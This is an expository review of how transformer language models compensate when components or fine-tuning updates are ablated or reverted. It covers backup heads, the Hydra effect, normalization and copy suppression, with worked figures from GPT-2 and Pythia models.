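# Self-repair and compensation in ablation tests of localized fine-tuning updates

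## Fine-tuning updates and the tests used to locate them

Fine-tuning is further training that gives an existing language model a new skill or habit. The developer starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and continues training toward a narrower goal such as solving mathematics problems or following instructions. Both stages adjust the same numbers, the model's weights. The *fine-tuning update* is the difference between the weights after fine-tuning and the weights before it:

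$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Here θ is the full list of weights. One can take the difference for the whole model or a single part of it.

Researchers want to know which part of the fine-tuning update Δ carries the new skill. If they knew, they could identify which weights to edit or remove when a skill is unwanted, and developers could store a fine-tuned model as a small patch on the original. An obvious way to test a proposed part is to undo it and measure how much of the skill the model loses. However, the rest of the network still runs during the test, and how it responds to the change depends on the network's design.

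### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running vector is called the *residual stream*. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added, so removing one layer's contribution changes the input to every later layer.

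Each layer has an attention block followed by an *MLP* block (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network). The attention block moves information between token positions using several *heads* that work in parallel. In each head, the query and key weights determine which positions it draws on, while the value and output weights determine what it takes from them and adds to the stream. The MLP block processes each position separately. Most models also apply normalization, often LayerNorm, before each block to rescale the stream to a standard size. Removing a large contribution from the stream therefore makes the rest count for relatively more.

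At the end the model converts the stream into one score per token in its vocabulary, the *logit*. The probability of token *a* is

$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

where *z* is the logit. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, note, so a single logit means little by itself. Experimenters often track a *logit difference* instead: the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. It moves continuously, which accuracy does not. A model can lose most of its lead for the right answer and still rank it first.

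Fine-tuning may change every weight or only some. A *LoRA adapter* (low-rank adaptation) is a pair of thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to a frozen pretrained weight matrix W, giving W + BA. Only B and A are trained. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 16, this reduces the number of trained weights from 16.8 million to about 131,000. The product BA is the update for that matrix, and removing the adapter undoes it exactly. The developer chooses in advance which matrices get an adapter, so a LoRA update is confined to those matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit, so whether its updates are confined must be tested.

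### Small updates and small grafts

An early case for confinement came from Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They marked a subset of weights with a mask γ, which has a one for each chosen weight and a zero for every other, and built a "grafted" model:

$$\bar{\theta}(\gamma) = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma \odot \Delta$$

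The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The weights selected by the mask keep their fine-tuned values, and the rest return to their pretrained values. To find a mask, Panigrahi and colleagues started with the weights that fine-tuning had changed most, then optimized the mask for 100 steps without changing the weight values.

Their main model was RoBERTa-base, a small text classifier by present standards, fine-tuned on 13 tasks such as sentiment and paraphrase detection. Grafts of at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) kept most of the skill. With the larger training sets, the grafts averaged 91.3 on single-sentence tasks, compared with 92.0 for the full fine-tuned models, and 80.9 on two-sentence tasks, compared with 84.3. For GPT-2, the grafts needed 0.05% of the weights.

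Weights chosen only for how far they had moved made much worse grafts at these tiny sizes, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. The 2023 finding also depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, which seriously limits how widely it applies. Models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent had good sparse grafts, but models trained with AdamW, a common choice for language models, had them only when training included a penalty on total weight movement.

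*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) revived interest by comparing public models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Reinforcement learning had changed only about 5–30% of the weights, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers, changed 85–94%. The reinforcement learning changes were spread in similar proportions across nearly every weight matrix in nearly every layer, except the normalization layers, which barely changed.

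Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained the starting model with every weight outside the changed subset frozen. Under one algorithm, PRIME, the restricted run scored 72.2% on a mathematics benchmark, against 69.8% for full training, and about 90% of its weights matched those from full training. This is strong evidence that the other weights did not need to change. But the experiment removed nothing from the finished model, so it does not measure what that model would lose.

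Later work has cast doubt on the sparsity itself. Models usually compute in bfloat16, a coarse number format that rounds away any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% show no change after rounding. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, ran the same training in the finer float32 format, performance was identical but the sparsity disappeared. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the unchanged weights with a test suited to bfloat16 and found 36–92% after reinforcement learning, against 0.6–18.8% after supervised tuning. They argue that rounding cannot fully explain the sparsity, because the training software accumulates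 small changes in float32. They also argue that the updates are persistently concentrated in certain regions of the weights.

The threshold for counting a weight as changed matters as much as the format. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its tensor (the block of weights it belongs to). By that standard, no weights changed in a LoRA run on a 32-billion-parameter model or in a full fine-tune of a 14-billion-parameter one. Papers also disagree about where updates occur. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) places most reinforcement-learning updates in the middle layers.

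The contrast between training methods has held up better. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model grades a student's own outputs token by token. In one matched comparison, distillation left 83% of weights below the change threshold, while supervised tuning left 27%. The changes were again spread across layers.

Evidence conflicts on whether it matters which weights are trained. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, trained 20 different random 1% subsets of the weights in small Qwen models, and nearly all matched full reinforcement learning despite having almost no weights in common. Zhang and colleagues, on a similar-sized model, found that subsets chosen for their influence on the model's output clearly beat random ones, with 0.1% of the weights recovering 85% of the gain from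 full training. Learning rates may account for some of the conflict, since Adewuyi and colleagues used a rate 100 times higher for their 1% subsets than for full training. Either way, a map of which weights changed does not show which changes the finished model depends on, and finding that out requires intervening on the model.

### Ablating, reverting and keeping

*Ablation* means removing or replacing a component's output or weights to see what the model loses. Older methods change activations, the values a component produces for a particular input. Weight-based methods replace stored parameters and let the component compute its output with the new ones.

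| Intervention | What changes | What still runs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A component's output becomes zero | All other components; later ones receive the altered stream |
| Mean ablation | The output becomes its average over many inputs | As above |
| Resample ablation | The output becomes the one from a different input | As above |
| Zeroing weights | Chosen weights become zero | The whole network, minus the pretrained function of those weights |
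| Reverting | Chosen weights return to their pretrained values | The whole network, including every other update |
| Keeping | All weights except the chosen ones return to their pretrained values | The pretrained network plus the chosen update |

Keeping is the operation that Panigrahi and colleagues call grafting. Reverting subtracts the selected part of the update from the fine-tuned weights, giving θ_ft − γ ⊙ Δ, so reverting one set of weights is the same as keeping all the others.

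Zeroing fine-tuned weights removes much more than reverting them to their pretrained values, because updates are usually small compared with the weights they modify. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on pictures of financial charts. The update to the attention value and output weights averaged about 1% of the size of the pretrained weights. Zeroing those weights would remove the pretrained values along with the update, so the resulting damage would reveal little about fine-tuning. Panigrahi and colleagues found that when they set the weights outside a region to zero instead of to their pretrained values, even regions holding 90% of the model showed no skill without retraining.

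Replacing an activation has a different drawback, described in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025). It overwrites the information that had already reached that point, so the experimenter cannot tell whether the component was producing the information or passing it along. Swapping weights leaves the incoming stream in place and changes only what the component does with it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how a model develops during training, uses both operations on a single attention head. Copying the mature head's output into an early version of the model tests whether that output is enough. Copying the head's weights tests whether what the head has learned is enough when its input is the early model's less developed stream.

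The *direct effect* of a component is what it writes directly to the output, with every other component held fixed. The *total effect* of an intervention is the full change in the output, including the changes it causes in later components. An ordinary revert test measures only the total effect. Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the logit difference. If an experimenter deletes its output and later components respond to the changed stream by adding 1.5 more than before, the direct effect of the deletion is a loss of 2.0 and the total effect is a loss of 0.5.

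### From a small loss to an absent skill

Liao and colleagues argue that experimenters cannot conclude that a set of weights does not carry a skill just because the model performs almost as well after the update in those weights is reverted. The small loss accurately measures the effect of that edit in that network, but it does not establish that the update contributed nothing. In some of their own models, reverting an update caused little loss, yet keeping only that update recovered much of the skill.

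*Self-repair* can break the inference. Within the same forward pass, the single run from input to prediction, other components change their output and offset part of the damage, without any change to the weights. Researchers first observed it in language models when ablating ordinary pretrained functions, where it appeared as "backup" attention heads and the "Hydra effect". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) concludes more generally that a component's measured importance depends on which other components remain available. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero, mean and resample ablation as all open to this problem.

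A skill can also survive a revert because fine-tuning stored it in two places. If two updates each raise the right answer's logit enough to make it the top output, reverting either one leaves accuracy unchanged, even without any other component responding. The logit difference would still fall, which is one reason to measure it. Nief and colleagues found something close to this in models fine-tuned on made-up facts about films. Some models could retrieve a fact through weights active while processing an actor's name, or through weights active at the last token before the answer. In some cases either route was enough alone, while in others the model needed both. Duplicate updates and self-repair can occur together, and a single accuracy score after a revert is not enough to tell them apart.

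*Relearning*, unlike both of these, requires further training. It cannot explain a small loss measured straight after a revert, but it can affect any test in which an experimenter removes weights and then trains the model a little more before testing it. If a skill returns after that training, it may have been rebuilt in weights that never held it, and Adewuyi and colleagues' results with random subsets suggest that many different sets of weights could hold it. Retraining the same weights can even improve performance. On a task that asks whether a sentence answers a given question, Panigrahi and colleagues' graft scored 84.7% with its fine-tuned values, and 87.4% after they retrained those few weights from their pretrained values.

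## How self-repair was found and measured

Three studies between 2022 and 2024 showed that language models repair themselves under ablation. All three replaced activations in pretrained models, so none measured the effect of reverting a fine-tuning update. But most later work uses their basic measurement, a comparison of direct and total effects.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues came across self-repair while checking their own work for *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traces how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model, released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Over 100,000 such prompts, it scored the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names.

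Roughly, the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. Some heads detect that "John" is repeated. A second group uses that signal to steer later attention away from "John". At the last token, the *name-mover heads* attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues found the name-movers with path patching. They ran the model on a normal prompt but replaced one head's contribution to the output with the contribution it makes on a prompt containing three unrelated names. All other attention heads kept their original outputs, so the change in the logit difference approximates the head's direct effect. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head, both counted from zero) stood out for pushing the right name up. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 pushed it down, so they called these negative name-movers.

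They then ablated all three name-movers together to check whether they had missed other heads that do the same job. They replaced each head's output with its average over prompts with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching on the damaged model, they found other heads now writing the right name. They called eight of these backup name-movers. More generally, a *backup component* has little effect in the intact model but matters once another component is gone. Four of the eight behave much like the main name-movers, two copy both names about equally, and the last two attend mainly to the wrong name. Wang and colleagues selected heads whose effect after the ablation exceeded 2% and which had no other role in the circuit, a cutoff they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary.

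The ablation also changed both negative heads. They lowered the right name's score less than before, and head 10.7 began to raise it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later studied that head in detail and attributed 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task to copy suppression, the type of mechanism the head uses.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured the same circuit again in 2026, using zero ablation and a single sentence template. Removing the three main heads lowered the logit difference by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. Before the ablation, the three main heads together contributed 2.52 directly, the eight backups 0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. Afterwards, the main heads contributed nothing, the backups 1.68 and the other heads 0.39. The backups therefore made up 1.11 of the lost 2.52, and heads outside the documented backup group made up another 1.16. The eight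 backups account for only about half of the repair, although the usual account attributes it to them alone.

The new measurements also show what happens when the backups go as well:

| Heads removed | Sum of the losses from removing each head alone | Loss from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three main name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

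Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The excess over that sum, 0.63, is called an *interaction*. Random sets of eleven heads show almost no interaction. An experimenter who tested the heads one at a time would find an average loss of about 0.1 for each main head and less than 0.05 for each backup, and might reasonably conclude that the model hardly uses any of them for this task. Removing all eleven still leaves about half of the original logit difference, so other parts of the model also contribute to the answer.

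The intact model's behavior does not reveal the backup heads. Wang and colleagues built a reduced circuit without the backup or negative heads, ablated every head outside it, and still came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. The omission made a clear difference only when they knocked out the same heads in the circuit and in the full model. The full model then kept much more of its performance than the circuit did.

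### The Hydra effect

After self-repair was seen in a single circuit in a small model, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for it in a 7-billion-parameter model in *The Hydra Effect*. The model had 32 layers and the design of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They tested factual recall with 1,209 unfinished statements, for example that the baseball player Honus Wagner "professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the token the intact model ranked first.

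They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was its direct effect. Because the final residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, one can pass a single layer's output through the last steps of the model and read off its share of the logit:

$$\text{DE}_l = \left[\frac{a_l}{\sigma}\, G\, W_U\right]_i$$

Here *a* is the output of layer *l* at the last token, σ is the normalization scale from the intact run, G is a set of learned scaling factors, W_U is the *unembedding matrix* that turns the stream into logits, and *i* is the top-ranked token. Holding σ fixed makes the shares add up. McGrath and colleagues also subtracted the mean logit to remove any shift shared by all tokens.

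The second measure was the total effect of resample ablation on the same logit, averaged over 15 replacement prompts because single replacements were noisy.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and also deprives later layers of information they may need. Outside the late layers, the two measures were only weakly correlated.

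To see where the difference came from, they ablated one attention layer and recomputed the direct effect of every later layer. In their examples, ablating attention layer 18 raised the contribution of attention layer 20 and left the other attention layers almost unchanged. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They noted that the comparison is loose, because sometimes only one component compensates, and it does not make up the whole loss.

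Many late MLP layers lower the logit of the top token in the intact model, but they lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. In this effect, called *suppression release*, the output rises because a component that counteracted the removed signal now has less to counteract.

For the full set of prompts, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in direct effect of all later attention and MLP layers and compared this sum with the direct effect of the ablated layer. Ablating the middle layers produced the strongest response, which restored about 70% of the lost logit. On average, the repair was incomplete for every ablated layer past 13.

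The relationship was tightest at layer 23, where the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the prompt-to-prompt variation in the response. That figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the damage was repaired. Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLP layers reducing their suppression. Attention layers contributed more when an earlier layer was ablated. The 70% therefore combines two processes, only one of which is the Hydra effect in the strict sense.

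McGrath and colleagues separate the two with a small model. Let a component pass on its input *u*, so that *x* = *u*, and let a later component add some function *f*:

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

Two simple mechanisms could leave the output *y* unchanged when the experimenter sets *x* to zero. Under *erasure*, *f* = −*x*, so the later component cancels whatever the first one writes, and the output is zero both before and after the ablation. Under *self-repair*, *f* is zero when *x* = *u* and becomes *u* otherwise, so the output is *u* both before and after.

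If *u* = 2, the direct effect of *x* is 2 and the total effect of removing it is zero in both cases. The later component's contribution *f* also rises by 2 in both, from −2 to 0 under erasure and from 0 to 2 under self-repair. A sum of changes, such as the one behind the 70% figure, therefore does not distinguish the two cases. One must also check the level of the contribution to see whether the later component was pushing against the answer before the ablation or is pushing toward it afterwards.

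A small loss after ablation means different things under complete erasure and self-repair. If the first component's signal was completely erased before reaching the output, the small loss correctly shows that the component made no net difference. In self-repair, the signal did reach the output, and another part of the model supplied it once the component was removed. Real MLP layers usually cancel only part of a signal, so both effects can contribute to the same small loss.

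McGrath and colleagues ablated entire layers, so the experiment could not show which heads within layer 20 responded or what in the residual stream triggered them. Ablating a whole layer is also a drastic change, and smaller ablations might give tidier results.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tried the smaller ablations. They removed one attention head at a time and, instead of a curated task, used The Pile, a large public collection of training text. Their main run covered a million tokens with Pythia-1B, and they repeated the measurements on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. They again used resample ablation, with replacement outputs from unrelated text, and defined self-repair as

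$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Say a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit. Replacing its output with something irrelevant changes its direct effect by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative value for a head that had been helping means that the ablation also damaged later components, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage and treat separately.

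Many heads in the later layers of every model were partly self-repaired. Most heads contribute substantially on only a few tokens, so the main comparison used the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. The repair was incomplete on average, as in the Chinchilla model, but the amount varied widely between heads in the same layer and between tokens for the same head. Rushing and Nanda state that no simple rule, such as a constant 70% repair of late heads, fits their data. One head in Pythia-410M had sizable direct effects, but their size had no clear relation to the loss from ablating it.

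On some tokens, self-repair was larger than the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit rises by 0.1 without it, the measured self-repair is 0.6. Such a head looks harmful in an ablation test even though its own contribution favored the correct token. When results are averaged over many tokens, these increases can cancel real losses on other tokens.

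Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms. One is normalization. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that is helping to predict the next token often writes in a direction the stream already points in, so removing its output shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. When nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

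$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

A small change in scale can repair part of the loss from ablating a head. If the correct logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so rescaling alone has repaired 0.19.

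The clearest evidence comes from heads in the last layer of the Pythia models. Attention and MLP blocks in the same Pythia layer read the same input, so no later block can respond to these heads, yet some of them still showed self-repair. On the tokens where one Pythia-160M head contributed most, ablating it shrank the scale in 91% of cases when its output was replaced with a resampled one, 99% with an average and 100% with zeros. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where the head had been helping.

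Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The estimate is rough because they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, as the unrestricted values were too extreme to interpret. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity and usually smaller than the direct effect.

In the other mechanism, which they call *anti-erasure*, removing a head stops individual neurons from suppressing its effect. McGrath and colleagues had seen the same release from suppression in whole MLP layers. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a neuron responding to the head's output subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. On any given token, a few neurons accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most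 responsive neuron in the final layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

The neurons responsible for self-repair changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens. Around 40% of the neurons in the final layer also shifted slightly, in both directions, and much of that movement cancelled out. An experimenter therefore has no fixed list of repair neurons to switch off before running other ablations.

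Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about what self-repair means for circuit discovery. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of a component's effect rarely changes which ones an experimenter picks out, and the errors fall mostly on borderline cases. This reasoning applies less well to a test that reports how much of a fine-tuning gain an update accounts for, because the result of that test is the size of the effect.

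### Whether dropout causes it

Self-repair is surprising because no part of a model goes missing in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from *dropout*, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen activations at each step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Training this way would favor backup components that can take over when others are removed.

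The Chinchilla-type model is strong evidence that self-repair does not require dropout. It was trained without any form of dropout or the related methods that skip whole layers at random, and it still restored about 70% of the lost logit in its middle layers. McGrath and colleagues consider the dropout hypothesis disproved, and as a general explanation of self-repair, it is. Dropout could still make self-repair stronger, but none of the three studies tested this by training two otherwise identical models with and without it. Comparing the repair rates of GPT-2 small and the Chinchilla-type model would not settle the question, because the models differ in size, training data and much else, and were tested on different tasks with different ablations.

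McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may produce a kind of natural dropout. If weight updates occasionally break a component, a network that tolerates the failure will do better during training, even though the tolerance has no use later. They present this as conjecture and did not test it.

Rushing and Nanda favor a different explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that many layers do similar work, each reducing the error left in the stream's current estimate of the answer. An early head that performs a task also changes the stream in a way that makes later heads less likely to repeat it. When an experimenter removes the early head, the cue for the task remains and a later head responds to it, so no part of the network needs to detect damage.

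There is some evidence for this in GPT-2 small. When Rushing and Nanda fed the backup name-movers the earlier residual stream that the main name-movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. The backups also copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated, so they are probably working heads that contribute little on the indirect-object task. In GPT-2 medium, Rushing and Nanda found a head whose contribution shrank when they added its own output back to its input, and shrank further the more they added. One would expect this if the head's output also serves as a signal that its task is complete. They describe the hypothesis as speculative and note that many heads do specialized work that later layers could not easily repeat.

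After ablation, normalization divides by the length of a shorter vector, so the self-repair it produces would occur whatever the training method. A single cause for all self-repair is therefore unlikely.

### What the direct readout misses in early layers

All three studies found the compensating components by measuring their direct contribution to the logits. This method works near the end of the network, where layers write in directions that the unembedding matrix turns into tokens. It works poorly for early layers, which mostly write intermediate information for later layers to use. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects, even though the layers' direct effects were almost zero.

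Some components have zero direct effect by construction. The model computes its prediction from the last token's residual stream, so a head acting at an earlier token can influence the answer only through later attention heads. In the Mary and John sentence, the heads that detect the repeated name act at the second "John", several tokens before the answer.

Suppose such a head is essential and has no backup, and ablating it lowers the correct logit by 3. Its direct effect is zero, so the formula gives a self-repair of −3, which counts as breakage. Now suppose a second early head supplies the same information when the first is missing. The logit does not change, and the formula gives zero. The repair is complete, but the measurements are the same as for a head that does nothing.

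*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that every compensating component found so far sits in a late layer because self-repair has been measured through direct effects on the output. The evidence is consistent with this explanation. All eight backup name-movers are in the last three layers of GPT-2 small, and Rushing and Nanda studied repairing neurons only in final MLP layers. They call their reliance on direct effects a serious limitation. It also weakens their side observation that heads that look up the previous token do not seem to be self-repaired. In the indirect-object circuit, those heads pass information to other heads and not to the output, so measuring direct effects would probably miss any repair of them.

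These studies therefore left open whether early layers compensate for one another. McGrath and colleagues also asked whether a layer that restores a lost logit restores the information that the ablated layer would have passed on. The uncertainty about early layers matters for fine-tuned models because their updates are not confined to the last few layers. Reinforcement learning, for instance, changes weights in nearly every layer, and a direct contribution near zero from an early layer is weak evidence about what the update does there.

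## What the compensation consists of

The self-repair that McGrath and colleagues measured came partly from components that added more and partly from components that subtracted less. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja et al., 2026) measures these two effects separately, along with the effect of normalization. Its method accounts for the whole gap between the direct contribution an experimenter removes and the reduction that reaches the output.

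The task is again indirect-object identification, and the score is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's logit. Gupta and colleagues ablated *retrieval heads*, which attend from the last token to the correct name and raise that name's logit, like the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small.

### The accounting identity

Let *m* be the lead and *a* a component's direct contribution to it. Gupta and colleagues calculate every *a* with the final normalization scale from the intact run, even after an ablation. They sort the attention heads and MLP layers into the ablated heads, the *copy-suppression heads* (which lower the logit of a word that earlier layers are copying from the prompt) and everything else. Writing Δ for the value in the damaged run minus the value in the intact run, they define five quantities:

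| Term | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Output harm, H | −Δm | How far the lead fell |
| Deficit, D | −ΣΔa over the ablated heads | The direct contribution removed |
| Suppression release, R | ΣΔa over the copy-suppression heads | How much less those heads subtract |
| Backup response, B | ΣΔa over all other heads and MLP layers | The net change in what they contribute |
| Normalization, N | Δ(m − Σa), summing over all components | The change that fixed-scale contributions leave out |

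The five are related by

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

The lead equals the sum of all direct contributions plus a remainder, so by definition its change is −D + R + B + N, and H is that change with the sign reversed. In a network with no self-repair, R, B and N would be zero and H would equal D. Only the measured sizes of these terms are evidence, and they depend partly on how the experimenter sorts the heads. If the experimenter fails to recognize a copy-suppression head, its release counts toward B, but the total repair, D − H, stays the same.

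In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, Gupta and colleagues set the outputs of the ten strongest retrieval heads to zero and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The lead fell by 0.97 logits less than the heads' direct contribution. Release supplied 0.32 of this and the backup response 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for normalization. If the ten heads had contributed, say, 2.0 logits, the lead would have fallen by

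$$2.0 - 0.32 - 0.51 - 0.14 = 1.03$$

and an ablation test would have registered about half of what the heads were writing to the output.

### Why a suppressing head subtracts less

McDougall and colleagues described copy suppression in 2023 after studying head 10.7, one of the two negative name-movers in GPT-2 small. In their example, "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 then attends to the earlier "love" and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

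The head's weights fit this description closely. When McDougall and colleagues gave its query weights the direction that represents predicting a token as input, the best-matching key was that same token's for 96% of the vocabulary. For 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token put it among the ten tokens whose logits fell most. When they removed everything the head does except these two behaviors, it kept 77% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text.

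In the indirect-object task, the name-movers write a prediction of the correct name into the residual stream. This prediction causes head 10.7 to attend to that name and reduce its lead over the other name. McDougall and colleagues replaced the name-movers' contribution to the head's input with one from prompts about unrelated names. The head then attended to both names almost equally, with a difference in attention of 0.08. For head 11.10, the other negative name-mover, the difference was 0.0006. A head that lowers both names by similar amounts hardly changes the difference between them, so the correct name regains the part of its lead that the head had been removing.

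The amount available for release can therefore be measured before any ablation. It is the total that the copy-suppression heads subtract in the intact model, which Gupta and colleagues call *standing suppression*. In GPT-2 XL it is 0.41 logits, about 9% of the lead, and ablating the ten retrieval heads released 0.32 logits of it. Release cannot exceed the standing suppression unless the suppressing heads start to promote the answer, as head 10.7 did when Wang and colleagues ablated the name-movers. When twenty or more heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the backup response was at least twice as large as the release.

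These figures agree well with the older estimate for GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of self-repair to copy suppression. This is the two negative heads' share of the summed change of all later components, excluding normalization. The same calculation for GPT-2 XL gives 0.32 out of 0.83, also 39%. The exact match is partly luck, because the share drops to a third or less once twenty heads are removed.

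Suppressing heads also compensate for one another. After head 10.7 has lowered a word's logit, head 11.10 has less of a prediction to suppress. Ablating 10.7 restores that prediction, and 11.10 often suppresses it instead. An experimenter who ablates the suppressing heads one at a time will underestimate their effects too.

### What sets off the backup heads

McDougall and colleagues found from the weights of GPT-2 small that backup heads attend less to a name when the name-movers are copying it, whereas negative heads attend more. Backup heads raise the logit of whatever name they attend to, so when the name-movers are removed and the backup heads attend to the name again, the lead recovers.

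The trigger for this change is less clear than the trigger for copy suppression. When McDougall and colleagues removed only the direction for the correct name from the name-movers' output, most backup heads' contributions barely changed, so those heads must depend more on other information in that output than on the name itself. Even the negative heads rely partly on such information, which the researchers could not identify.

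In the Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads only, so every other component still received it. The copy-suppression heads subtracted less, as expected. The backup heads' contributions hardly changed or fell slightly, even though they had increased when the retrieval heads were ablated entirely. The backup response in these models therefore depends on changes that reach the backup heads through other components. This is hard to reconcile with evidence from GPT-2 small's weights, which points to a direct connection. The two model families may differ, or the direct connection may be too weak to produce the response by itself.

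### Damaged weights

Self-repair also occurs when a component's weights are damaged but the component still runs. Gupta and colleagues tested this with *quantization*, which stores weights in a coarser number format to save memory. In Pythia-410M, they rounded the query, key, value and output weights of the top retrieval heads to 4 bits, which allows at most 16 levels. The heads still attended and wrote to the residual stream, so D here is the measured drop in their direct contribution.

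With ten heads quantized, that contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the lead fell by only 0.54. The rest of the network made up the other 1.16 logits, or 68% of the deficit. Gupta and colleagues deliberately worsened the rounding by stretching its range threefold on one side, so these figures do not describe a well-made quantized model. With careful rounding, the deficit was smaller and the same model made up 45% of it.

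Quantizing a component is closer to reverting an update than zero ablation is, because both leave the component active with different weights, and later layers receive a changed signal instead of a missing one. But quantization error is not a learned skill, and the damaged heads performed a pretrained function, so the 68% does not indicate how much repair to expect after reverting a fine-tuning update.

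### Repair in larger models

The ten strongest retrieval heads contribute more in some models than in others, so removing them does not damage every model equally. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, at the point where each had a deficit of 0.5 logits. They estimated the output at that point by interpolating between neighboring steps of each ablation series.

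Self-repair in Pythia-410M restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the model had lost, so the correct name's lead ended 0.05 above its value in the intact model. In Pythia-12B it restored only about 0.12, leaving a loss of 0.38 logits. In an ablation test of the smaller model, heads that directly contribute half a logit would appear to do nothing, or even to be mildly harmful.

Much of the difference comes from copy suppression. The copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model, a quarter of the lead, but 0.2 logits in the 12B model. Release from this suppression offset about 73% of the deficit in the smaller model and just over 10% in the larger one. McDougall and colleagues reported in 2024 that copy-suppression heads are weaker in larger models, including Llama-2 7B and 13B.

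A second comparison lists every term for 2,000 new prompts, where the deficit is roughly 0.8 logits. Some rows are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Pythia model | D | R | B | N | H | Share of D repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
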